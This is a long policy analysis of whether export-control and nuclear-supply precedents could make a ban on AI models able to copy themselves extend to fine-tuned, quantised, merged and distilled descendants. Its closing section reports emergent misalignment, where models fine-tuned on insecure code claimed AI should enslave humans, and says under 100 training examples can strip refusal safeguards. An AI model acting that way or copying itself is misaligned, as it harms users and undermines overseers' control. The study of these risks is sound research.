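Technology and software can stop being subject to the EAR if someone publishes them without restrictions on further distribution. Section 734.7 lists ways to do this, including posting on a public website, open library collections, subscriptions available to anyone and unlimited distribution at a conference. Submitting a manuscript or dataset to a journal's editors also qualifies if the author intends the material to become public once the journal accepts it. An engineer who uses only published American technology therefore adds no controlled content to the resulting design.

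The exception for encryption depends on the form of the software. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it is object code (the compiled form that a computer runs) and the corresponding source code meets separate criteria. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk may be.

The exception for firearms covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or just its frame or receiver (the main body), when someone posts it online. It applies if the file is in an electronic format such as G-code, a language for controlling machine tools, and is ready for a machine tool or 3D printer to use.

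Model weights resemble firearm files, since anyone with a suitable computer can run them. If a red line exempted published material, as the EAR generally does, a developer could free a model and its descendants from the prohibition by posting the weights online. The EAR's exception for firearm files would be a more useful precedent, because those files remain subject to the EAR even when the public can download them.

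### Why regulators set thresholds

Before March 1987, any American content, however small, made a foreign product subject to the EAR. BIS wrote in the 2008 rule that allies had "strenuously objected" to American control over products with trivial amounts of American content. The United States introduced thresholds for parts and components in 1987 to ease what had become a major trade dispute. BIS extended the approach to software and technology in 1996.

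The other reasons were commercial. By 2008, American exporters and their foreign customers had complained that working out whether the rules applied was complicated. BIS recognised that a heavier compliance burden gave manufacturers more reason to buy parts elsewhere and "design out" American ones. It hoped that simpler rules would benefit American suppliers while preserving its control over products with significant American content. BIS judged whether content was significant by its sensitivity for the destination as well as its value.

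Some of this reasoning would apply to a red line. Checking every distant ancestor of a merged model could be expensive, and a threshold would spare developers from tracing minor contributions. But BIS wanted manufacturers to keep buying American parts, whereas states that had prohibited a model would want developers to avoid it. Without a threshold, developers might also avoid lawful models from the participating states and build on models from elsewhere, because a later finding that a model was forbidden could bind every model with even a trace of it.

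## Nuclear supply conditions that follow material and copied plants

Before a country sells a reactor or a uranium enrichment plant, it obtains promises from the buyer's government. Some of these promises cover things the buyer makes later, such as plutonium from the reactor or a second plant that copies the first. The United States, by contrast, applies the EAR to products made in other countries without asking those countries' governments for permission. An AI red line, like the nuclear conditions, would rest on agreement between governments, so in that respect the nuclear conditions are a closer precedent than the EAR.

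### How governments accept the conditions

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group set common conditions for nuclear exports. The group began in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that a buyer could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, circulates the group's guidelines to its own members.

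The guidelines are not legally binding. Participating governments apply them through national law, according to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Many supply agreements include the same conditions, which makes them commitments between the supplier and recipient governments. A Pillsbury study notes that US law requires a bilateral agreement before nuclear material can be exported, and that these agreements give Washington a veto over some later transfers.

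One part of the system is binding under a treaty. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers exports for peaceful purposes to states without nuclear weapons. It forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect diversion to weapons. A country that exports only a reactor must therefore make sure that the nuclear material used or produced in the reactor is under safeguards, even though the country supplied none of that material.

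Buyers consent to these conditions only in a limited sense. A government that wants a reactor has to accept them or find a supplier outside the group, and the group acknowledges complaints that it imposes requirements on countries that had no part in writing them.

### Plutonium from a supplied reactor

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Inside a reactor, some of these atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium, so the reactor produces a material that can be used in weapons and that nobody supplied.

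Suppose Canada sells a reactor to Kenya, which fuels it with uranium from Namibia. The group's guidelines connect the plutonium the reactor produces to Canada. A rule based on content would not, because the plutonium contains nothing Canadian. The version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) requires Kenya to promise that certain safeguards will cover whatever Canada transferred and any listed items "processed, or produced or used in connection with such transfers". Those items include the plutonium, which is produced in connection with the reactor, and the Namibian uranium, which is used in connection with it.

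This promise is a fallback because, since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whatever its origin. The connection with Canada would matter for safeguards only if Kenya's general agreement with the IAEA ended. If the IAEA could no longer apply safeguards, Canada and Kenya would have to work out their own checks. If Kenya rejected those checks, it should let Canada take back the items it had supplied and those derived from them. The group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) keep this right of return.

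The connection also gives Canada a say over what happens to the plutonium. Under the guidelines, suppliers should, where practicable, require mutual agreement on how the buyer stores, uses, alters or transfers weapons-usable material, and on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Kenya might therefore need Canada's agreement before separating plutonium that Kenya had produced itself.

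Kenya would need Canada's consent to send the plutonium to a third country, and that country would have to give the same assurances that Kenya gave. These assurances presumably include a promise to demand them from the next recipient. Unlike most versions of the foreign direct product rule, the guidelines do not end the conditions after a set number of steps.

A treaty could use similar wording for AI. The Brazilian model was "produced" in connection with access to the Californian one. If the Californian developer had required every customer to accept the conditions and pass them on, the Brazilian firm would have had to require the Chilean firm that distilled its model to accept them too.

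### Mixed material and proportional attribution

Suppliers have to know which material their conditions cover. Australia uses the term Australian Obligated Nuclear Material for uranium and other material subject to its agreements. Its safeguards office, ASNO, reported that all of this material was "satisfactorily accounted for" in 2015–16.

The accounting becomes harder when material from different suppliers is mixed. If a fuel plant combines 300 kg of uranium that carries an obligation to Australia with 700 kg that carries no obligation, nobody can separate out the Australian atoms, because the two batches are otherwise identical. One solution is to attribute the mixture proportionally, so that 30 percent of it counts as Australian-obligated.

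If the plant sends 400 kg of the 1,000 kg mixture to a reactor, 120 kg of the shipment carries the Australian obligation, as does 180 kg of the 600 kg that remains, so the total is still 300 kg. If the reactor then produces 4 kg of plutonium from the shipment, 1.2 kg of it counts as Australian-obligated. If Canada supplied the reactor and attached conditions to everything the reactor produced, all 4 kg would carry an obligation to Canada, and 1.2 kg of that would also carry the obligation to Australia.

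Nuclear material accounting works because the quantities sum to a total that an inspector can check. The inspector can weigh the material, compare it with the records and investigate a shortfall. States could attribute 30 percent of a merged model to a forbidden parent, but if the owner made ten copies, each would have the same 30 percent share, so an inspector would have no fixed total to check.

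A state can do less with 1.2 kg of plutonium than with 4 kg, but a model's abilities may not scale with the share of its weights that come from a forbidden parent. A model with 30 percent of its weights from such a parent may have all of the parent's ability to copy itself, or none of it.

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003) also exempts exports of natural uranium to one country if they stay below 500 kg in 12 months. Because the limit covers the year's total, a supplier cannot avoid it by splitting a large order into small parcels. The threshold is based on weight, whereas the EAR's de minimis rule is based on price. A quantity limit would do little to control a model, since one copy can be used to make any number of others.

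### How obligations on material end

Obligations on nuclear material usually end once the material is consumed, too diluted to be useful for nuclear purposes, or practicably irrecoverable. A reactor consumes uranium-235 by splitting its atoms. Traces of plutonium spread through tonnes of waste may be so difficult to recover that continued control would serve little purpose.

Model weights have no obvious equivalent to nuclear material being used up or becoming irrecoverable. Running a model does not use up its weights, and deleting one copy does not make the others harder to recover. A right like Canada's to take back plutonium would not work for weights either, because a Singapore firm could return weights it got from California and keep a copy.

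Dilution is the closest of the three. A developer could fine-tune a model so heavily, or merge it with so many others, that little of the original seemed to remain. A laboratory can measure the concentration of diluted uranium and calculate how much work it would take to make the material useful again, but the proportion of original weights in a model would not show how easily someone could restore the forbidden ability.

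Before a supplier exports an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the most sensitive kinds, the guidelines require it to have an agreement with the buyer's government that includes "effective safeguards in perpetuity".

### Copied plants and the 20-year presumption

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, first to the level most reactors need and, if the operator continues, to the level needed for a bomb. Engineers who worked in an imported plant may learn enough to build another without further help from the supplier. The second plant might contain no imported parts, and the engineers might have kept no copies of the original drawings.

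The group's first guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), addressed this problem for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. (Heavy water allows some reactors to run on natural uranium.) Safeguards, physical protection and the ban on explosive use applied to a plant that used technology transferred by the supplier or "derived from transferred facilities". Derived technology included know-how the buyer's engineers had acquired from the imported plant. The definition of technology excluded published information, as the EAR generally does.

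Proving that engineers had used transferred know-how would often have been impossible. The 1978 guidelines therefore told suppliers to obtain a promise that safeguards would apply to any plant "of the same type" that the buyer built during an agreed period, which an annex set at a minimum of 20 years. The buyer had to accept a "conclusive presumption" that any such plant used the transferred technology, and could not rebut it even with proof that its engineers had developed the design independently. By contrast, BIS gives chip factories ways to overcome its presumption about advanced chips.

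A plant's type depended on its process. The annex listed four methods of separating uranium isotopes, one of reprocessing and three of making heavy water. Two gas centrifuge plants were of the same type, even if their machines looked different.

Suppose a country imported a centrifuge plant that began operating in 1979, under an agreement with a 20-year period.

| Plant the country built later | First operation | Result |
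|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant | 1990 | Presumed to use the imported technology, so safeguards apply |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 1993 | A different type, so the presumption does not apply |
| Centrifuge plant | 2000 | Outside the 20 years, so someone has to identify the technology as transferred |

When the period ended, the presumption stopped applying to new plants, but the 1990 plant remained under safeguards. The buyer, or the supplier in consultation with the buyer, could still identify the plant that opened in 2000 as using transferred technology, and the IAEA could then apply safeguards to it.

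The 20-year period began when a plant started operating, not when the supplier delivered the technology. If a country received only drawings and took 15 years to build its first plant, the 20 years began after those 15. The wording left unclear whether each further plant could start a new period. If it could, the presumption might never have ended for a country that kept building centrifuge plants.

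Neither the presumption nor the time limit depends on measuring material. An inspector needs to know only what process a plant uses and when it first operated, so states could adapt both to AI models. But they would need a narrower definition of type, because nearly all large language models work in broadly the same way. They would also need reliable dates, which are harder to verify for models. An enrichment plant is a large building that takes years to construct, whereas a developer can train a small student model on rented computers and give a false date for it.

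The guidelines also limited what a copied plant could do. Under the 1978 version, a buyer of enrichment technology should agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent, either in the imported plant or in any plant based on the same technology. The 2016 version tells suppliers to seek a legally binding promise on the 20 percent limit and no longer mentions consent as an exception. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for an AI red line that carries over to derived models, because it prohibits one specific use of copied plants and leaves their owners free to use them for other purposes.

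### Why suppliers stopped relying on the presumption

The presumption lasted until the early 2000s. It was still in the guidelines in 1992, and the paragraph on copied plants remained in March 2000. According to the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2002), Norway notified the agency in August 2001 that it was deleting that paragraph and the annex containing the presumption as part of a revision to remove "obsolete" text.

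Norway's note does not explain why they were obsolete. The likely reason is that in 1992 the group had adopted a requirement for safeguards on all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. If safeguards cover every enrichment plant in a country, the IAEA does not need to establish which ones are copies. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had argued for such a requirement in 1978. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said at the time that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology transfers because they lacked the necessary laws.

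For AI, the equivalent would be a red line that applied to every model in a participating state, regardless of its origin. But the nuclear group still uses derivation in some of its rules. A buyer needs the supplier's consent to export an enrichment plant, or equipment for one, that is of the same type as the supplied items and derived from them.

Derivation matters more when safeguards do not cover all of a country's nuclear facilities. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities, although India kept other facilities outside safeguards. Suppliers therefore still need to know whether material or technology has moved between the two.

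The group also added a second list in 1992, for equipment with both nuclear and other uses, after evidence emerged that a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had run a secret weapons programme. That country had bought industrial items outside the guidelines and used them to make items the guidelines covered. By adding the list, the group extended control to an earlier stage of production, much as BIS did in October 2022 when it began to control the advanced chips used to train AI models.

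Suppliers now also try to prevent copying. Under the 2016 guidelines, they should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the know-how for designing and manufacturing equipment for established enrichment technologies. They should supply plants only under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication", so that a buyer can operate the centrifuges without learning how to build them.

An AI developer does something similar when it sells access to a model over the internet and keeps the weights on its own computers. This protection is weaker, because the Brazilian firm needed only the Californian model's answers to train its own model, whereas nobody can build a centrifuge from the enriched uranium it produces.

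## United States controls on model weights in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export rule on model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, and it mentioned fine-tuning and quantisation by name. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, although BIS had told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce it. It is therefore a precedent for how a government might word a control on derived models, but it offers little evidence of how such a control would work.

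BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's general design, or competitors can work it out, but training new weights may be much harder. Weights are also easy to steal, since a thief can copy the file and send it anywhere in the world immediately. BIS saw some risk of theft even when an approved company in an allied country held the weights, so it focused on where and how securely companies stored them.

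### What entry 4E091 controlled

Entry 4E091 covered closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights, if training them took about 10^26 operations or more. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. BIS treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Perkins Coie gives the threshold as "more than" 10^26 operations, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives it as 10^26 "or more".

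Developers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model with this formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments used in training

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments of text takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold.

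The licence requirement applied to every destination. BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, which included Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom but not Singapore or Brazil. If the Californian original was unpublished and above the threshold, its developer would have needed a licence to sell the weights to the Singapore firm, and BIS would normally have refused.

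Companies from the listed places could receive weights under a licence exception if they met certain security standards and kept the weights out of arms-embargoed countries. BIS also allowed these companies to let their permanent employees access weights without a licence. A Brazilian engineer with a permanent job at the Californian developer could therefore have worked on the weights in California, even though the developer would have needed a licence to send the same file to a Brazilian company.

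### Published weights and models built on them

4E091 did not cover published weights, which was consistent with BIS's usual treatment of published technology. It also did not cover a closed model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks, according to a note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule's amendments. This threshold could therefore change as more advanced models were published.

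A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was below this floor. The note refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks, while the provision on these requests refers to an "average". Neither passage specifies the benchmarks, so a developer near the floor might have found it hard to predict BIS's answer.

The published model could come from any country. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model below that figure would have fallen outside 4E091, including those of American companies. This is reasonable for an export control, because licensing a file achieves little when foreign buyers can download an equally capable one. But a red line with a similar floor could fail when states most needed it, because if somebody published a model that could copy itself, the prohibition would lapse for other models that were no more advanced.

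According to the National Law Review, the exemption for published weights also covered models built on them, unless the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

Suppose the most advanced published model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed figure is the limit. A company in Texas could train this model for another 10^25 operations, keep the new weights secret and remain outside 4E091. If it added 3 × 10^25 operations, it would lose the exemption, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the entry's main threshold. Once the most advanced published model had taken more than 10^26 operations, the limit would be 25 percent of that model's operations.

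In this case, a model derived from one that was free of controls was also free of them, unless it had undergone a large amount of new training. Anyone drafting a red line would have to answer the opposite question of how much new training, if any, should free a derived model from a prohibition.

### Control through the training chips

BIS also applied 4E091 to weights trained entirely outside the United States, using paragraph (l) of section 734.9, the model-weights version of the foreign direct product rule. This paragraph treated a data centre much like a factory, so foreign weights that met the terms of 4E091 came under the EAR if the data centre that produced them, or a major component of it, was subject to the EAR and matched one of several entries for advanced chips and computers.

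Suppose a French developer trained a closed model in Finland, using 2 × 10^26 operations and advanced chips from a factory in Taiwan. The chips had never been in the United States, but the advanced computing version of the rule brought them under the EAR because the factory used machines made with American know-how. Under paragraph (l), training on those chips brought the weights under the EAR too, so the developer would have needed an American licence to send them to a customer in Brazil.

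In this example, American know-how was used to make a machine, the machine made the chips, and the chips trained the model. The weights are therefore three steps from the know-how. The plant route normally covers two steps. BIS reached the third by combining two versions of the rule, one for the chips and another for the weights.

Paragraph (l) applied to every destination and, unlike the advanced computing version, had no knowledge requirement. The French developer could not have avoided the rule by showing that it knew nothing about the Taiwanese factory's machines or the customer's plans.

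Coverage under paragraph (l) depended on the derived model's own classification and the chips used to make it. If two companies trained identical models from the same parent, one on controlled chips and the other on chips with no American connection, the paragraph could cover only the first company's model. BIS could have controlled lineage by adding a technology route, under which any model made with 4E091 weights would be a direct product of those weights, but the paragraph contained no such route.

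BIS also gave guidance to companies that rent out computing power. If a company was helping to train a 4E091 model for a customer headquartered outside the 19 listed places, BIS considered this a warning sign that the customer might export the weights without a licence. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for any licence required or tell the customer to do so. An AI regulator could use the same approach to learn about a derived model before its developer finished training it.

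### Fine-tuned, quantised and merged models

A note to paragraph (l) extended 4E091 to derived models. It covered foreign-produced weights that someone had "further trained or modified" after the original training by fine-tuning, quantisation or "other techniques".

The note ruled out the obvious defence that only the computation used to modify a model counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Quantising or fine-tuning a model usually takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training, so few derived models would have reached the threshold under that reading.

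Taken literally, however, the note covers any foreign model that someone has trained further, even a small one unrelated to any controlled model. BIS presumably meant that the parent model had to match 4E091 before anyone modified it.

The note also does not say which step produces a quantised file, so it is unclear which chips mattered. Paragraph (l) required controlled chips in the plant that produced the item. Suppose an Indian company bought the French weights and quantised them on an old laptop. Paragraph (l) would still have covered the smaller file if the French training counted as production, but might not have if only the quantisation on the laptop counted.

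Merging probably fell under "other techniques", since it modifies weights after training. The note set no minimum contribution from the controlled parent, so a merge might have been covered whether it took 5 percent or 95 percent of its weights from that parent. In this respect the note was closer to the see-through rule for military items than to the 10 and 25 percent thresholds that BIS applies to foreign goods with American parts.

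The note also did not limit the number of generations. If the Indian company's customer fine-tuned the quantised model, and another company merged the result, each new model was still a modified version of the French one. Their owners could take these models out of 4E091 in the same ways as the owner of any other model, such as by publishing the weights or waiting for the floor to rise. They could not do so by showing that fine-tuning had removed a dangerous ability, because the entry was based on training, not on what a particular model could do.

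In the opening example, the insurance model would have been covered if the Californian original met the terms of 4E091 and the Singapore firm fine-tuned it on controlled chips. If the firm used other chips, BIS could still have relied on its separate principle that American technology remains American when someone abroad builds on it.

### The 25 percent clause for data centres

The AI Diffusion Rule contained another 25 percent figure, in the conditions for *validated end users*. These were data-centre owners that BIS had approved to receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, they accepted limits on what they and their customers did with the chips.

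One condition prohibited them from training a 4E091 model outside the 19 listed places, or for a customer headquartered outside those places, without BIS permission. Fine-tuning was exempt if it took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model.

The clause bound the validated end user, including its parent companies and subsidiaries. If the Singapore firm had rented data-centre computing power from one of these companies, that company would have had to keep the firm's work within the limit. The clause would not have applied if the firm had used its own computers and never sought validated status.

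Only a very large training project would have exceeded the limit of 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, a data centre could have used up to 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning a model with 1 trillion weights on a billion tokens of insurance claims takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.003 percent of the original training.

The clause did not specify whether data centres had to add up successive rounds of fine-tuning. A customer could have trained a model for 20 percent of the original operations, then trained the result for another 20 percent. If each round counted separately, enough permitted rounds could have added up to more training than the original model received.

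Staying below 25 percent allowed the data centre to do the work but did not remove the model from 4E091, and the condition on storing controlled weights still applied to the result. Exceeding 25 percent did not remove it either. The rule's other 25 percent figure determined when a model derived from published weights lost its exemption. Neither figure is a precedent for releasing a derived model from control after enough new training.

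If a data centre broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its validated status or refuse it further chips. These powers would help enforce a red line, because BIS can act against a data centre's owner even if it cannot identify everyone who holds a copy of the weights. But they would do little about fine-tuning that needs only a few computers.

### Distillation and ordinary access to a model

Neither paragraph (l) nor the conditions for validated data centres mention distillation. A student model with newly trained weights is not obviously a modified version of its teacher, so 4E091 would normally have covered it only if its own training reached the threshold. A student that began as a cut-down copy of the teacher would have been easier to bring under the note.

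The Brazilian firm's model would have been far below the threshold. If the model had 8 billion weights and each of the firm's half a million answers contained 1,000 fragments of text, training on all the answers once would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one four-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. Even if the firm had first trained the model on 15 trillion fragments of ordinary text, the total would have been less than 1 percent of the threshold.

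Distillation also makes computation a less reliable proxy for performance. The Brazilian firm did not have to repeat the teacher's training, so counting only the student's operations leaves out much of the computation that contributed to the student's performance. A compute threshold could therefore miss a student that had acquired the forbidden ability.

BIS chose not to restrict the firm's access to the Californian model, because it wanted to protect the weights while letting people around the world use the models. It imposed no new restrictions on user applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software sends questions to a model and receives answers. Validated data centres could also provide API access, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

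The provision closest to a control on distillation was a security condition for validated data centres that held 4E091 weights. These data centres had to limit how quickly each interface could release information. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the data centre had to offer only a narrow API and secure it against "model extraction attacks".

That test would not have stopped the Brazilian firm. If the original's weights took up 200 gigabytes, copying them out in six months would require an interface that released about 1.1 gigabytes a day. Half a million answers of 4 kilobytes each total only 2 gigabytes, which the firm could have collected over several months at a small fraction of that rate. "Model extraction" can also mean training a copy on a model's answers, but the specific duty to prevent it applied only to interfaces fast enough to expose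 the weights.

Another version of the foreign direct product rule came closer to covering the student model. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's version for Russian and Belarusian military buyers and procurement organisations applied to any foreign item that was a direct product of listed technology or software. The technology could come from any category of the Commerce Control List, and 4E091 was a technology entry.

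If the Brazilian firm had knowingly sold its model to one of these buyers, BIS could have argued that the model was a direct product of the Californian weights. This version of the rule set no minimum size for the student model. The firm could have replied that it had used only the Californian model's answers, so its own model was not the "immediate product" of the weights. The definition of a direct product does not clearly resolve this, and BIS lost the basis for its argument when it removed 4E091.

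### From non-enforcement to repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. That month, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. It also told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

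This announcement did not change the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" only as a planned rule in the government's regulatory agenda. In November 2025, the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) still explained the rule to companies without mentioning the rescission. Paragraph (l) and its note on modified weights were still in section 734.9 in August 2026.

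For about 18 months, a company that exported 4E091 weights without a licence could therefore have broken the written rule while relying on BIS's promise not to act. Such a promise gives less protection than a repeal, because an agency can change its enforcement policy more easily than its regulations. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, removing 4E091 and paragraph (l).

American weights remain subject to the EAR unless their developer publishes them, because they are technology of US origin. Without their own entry on the Commerce Control List, they would usually be EAR99, and most exports would not need a licence. BIS can still restrict exports to particular users or for particular uses.

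Since the repeal, training a model abroad on controlled chips no longer brings its weights under the EAR through paragraph (l). The French developer could send its model from Finland to Brazil without an American licence, unless the weights had another connection to American technology or the transaction broke another rule.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, the US government sent a letter requiring Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences for its Mythos and Fable models. A worldwide shutdown followed. The government granted partial relief on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. The episode led to a lawsuit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, and a dispute over whether remote access to a model is an export.

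The EAR's definition of an export makes that dispute possible because it includes releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States as well as sending an item abroad. A release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology, or through a spoken or written exchange of technology.

When a customer in Brazil sends a question to a model in California, the weights stay in California. Only the answer crosses the border, and it does not normally reveal any of the weights. Ordinary remote access can therefore be read as not exporting the model. BIS's approach in January 2025 fits this reading, since it required licences for moving weights but left API access open.

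The opposing argument is that customers get most of a model's value without receiving its weights. A licence requirement for weights has little effect on a foreign user who can have the same model write software or plan an experiment over the internet. A model's answer could also contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a listed item. Those instructions would then be the export, whichever model produced them, and they could be controlled without a licence requirement for the weights.

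A licence requirement for weights can disrupt a service even if remote access is not an export. Developers may store copies of the weights in foreign data centres to serve customers there, and sending a new copy abroad is an export. Showing the weights to a foreign engineer in California also counts as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule had exceptions for many of these cases, but a licence requirement imposed by letter would need its own exceptions.

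A letter about named models is quicker and more precise than 4E091. The government does not have to choose a threshold that will cover the right models, and it can relax the requirement within weeks. But a name is a poor way to identify derived models. If a developer fine-tuned a named model and renamed the result, officials would have to decide whether the requirement still applied. They could avoid this problem if the letter covered every model that contained the original weights in altered form, as the note to paragraph (l) did.

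Student models, which are trained on another model's answers, would need separate wording. If a company in Brazil had trained a student on Fable's answers before 12 June, a requirement addressed only to Anthropic would not oblige the company to stop using it. Shutting down Fable would not disable the student either, because the student would have its own weights and run on the company's computers.

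## What carries over through fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

BIS's note on modified weights treated a fine-tuned or quantised model like its parent, regardless of what the new model could do. A red line on self-copying could justify that approach only if the ability to self-copy usually survives fine-tuning and quantisation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that abilities often survive, but trained behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, can change after very little work. The effects of merging are harder to predict because they depend on what the other parent model contains.

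### How each operation changes the weights

Fine-tuning adds a change to the original weights, so a weight w becomes w + Δw. If the developer trains every weight, the changes take up as much space as the original file. *Low-rank* fine-tuning, which produces the small adapter files mentioned earlier, restricts the changes so that they fit in fewer numbers. A language model keeps its weights in large tables, and a full set of changes to a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 16.8 million numbers. A low-rank version might store the changes as the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. The product can still alter every weight in the large table, but not independently of the others.

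Quantisation also changes each weight slightly, but the change is a rounding error that nobody chose for its effect on behaviour. Most methods divide the weights into small groups and fit the available values to each group's range. At 4 bits, a group that ranges from −0.16 to 0.14 gets values 0.02 apart, as in the earlier example. A group with a tenth of that range gets values 0.002 apart, so its rounding errors are smaller. Methods differ in how they form the groups and which weights they protect, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain different errors.

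Merging forms a weighted sum:

w = a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the same weight in the two parents, and a is the *merge coefficient*, the share given to the first parent. Suppose both parents were fine-tuned from one original model in which this weight was 0.1300. One developer's training added 0.0072 and the other's subtracted 0.0010, giving 0.1372 and 0.1290. An equal merge gives 0.1331, which is the original 0.1300 plus half of each change. The merge therefore dilutes each developer's change but keeps the whole original weight, whatever the value of a.

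### Why merging usually needs a common ancestor

Two models can do the same job with weights that do not correspond. A toy model with two neurons, the units that carry out a network's arithmetic, can illustrate this. Each neuron multiplies the input by one weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by a second weight. The model adds the two neurons' outputs.

| Model | Weights in neuron 1 | Weights in neuron 2 | Output when the input is 5 |
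|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 5 |
| B | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 5 |
| Equal merge of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both return whatever number they receive, and they differ only in the order of their neurons. Yet averaging their weights produces a model that returns zero for every input. *Model Merging* (2026) describes such differences in order as a primary obstacle to averaging models trained from different random starting weights. Fine-tuned versions of the same original mostly avoid the problem, because they start with their neurons in the same order and ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange them.

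One exception is the method in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which reorders one model's neurons to match the other's before averaging the two models. This is much harder with narrow networks, which have few neurons in each layer. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes another difficulty, which is that signals vary much less inside the merged model than inside its parents. Correcting this improves the merged model's performance.

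Merged models usually need a common ancestor, which makes one case simpler for a red line. If states prohibited the Californian original and someone merged two of its fine-tuned versions, both parents would already be derived models, and no choice of the coefficient a would reduce the original's contribution. The coefficient matters when the forbidden property entered only one parent, after the two had separated.

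### Light training and large changes in behaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as violent advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to a set of test questions 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

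The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, because "emergent" describes new and unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable language models. Control models did not become similarly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with a user who had explicitly requested it, for example for teaching. Two models derived from the same parent, with the same amount of training on nearly the same data, can therefore behave very differently.

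The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help, so an inspector who tested only refusals could have concluded that little had changed.

How much fine-tuning changes a model also depends on the original model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Qwen3.8-27B had an average susceptibility score of only 0.001 in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures such changes across several kinds of behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from the original model's internal signals as it processed the test questions. Some of a derived model's behaviour after narrow training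 may therefore come from the original model, even if the original never behaved that way.

Trained refusals are also fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, concludes that people can remove safeguards much more easily when they have the weights. Developers have tried to make published models resist harmful fine-tuning, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these protections. A finding that the Californian original refuses to help with weapons would therefore be weak evidence that its descendants also refuse.

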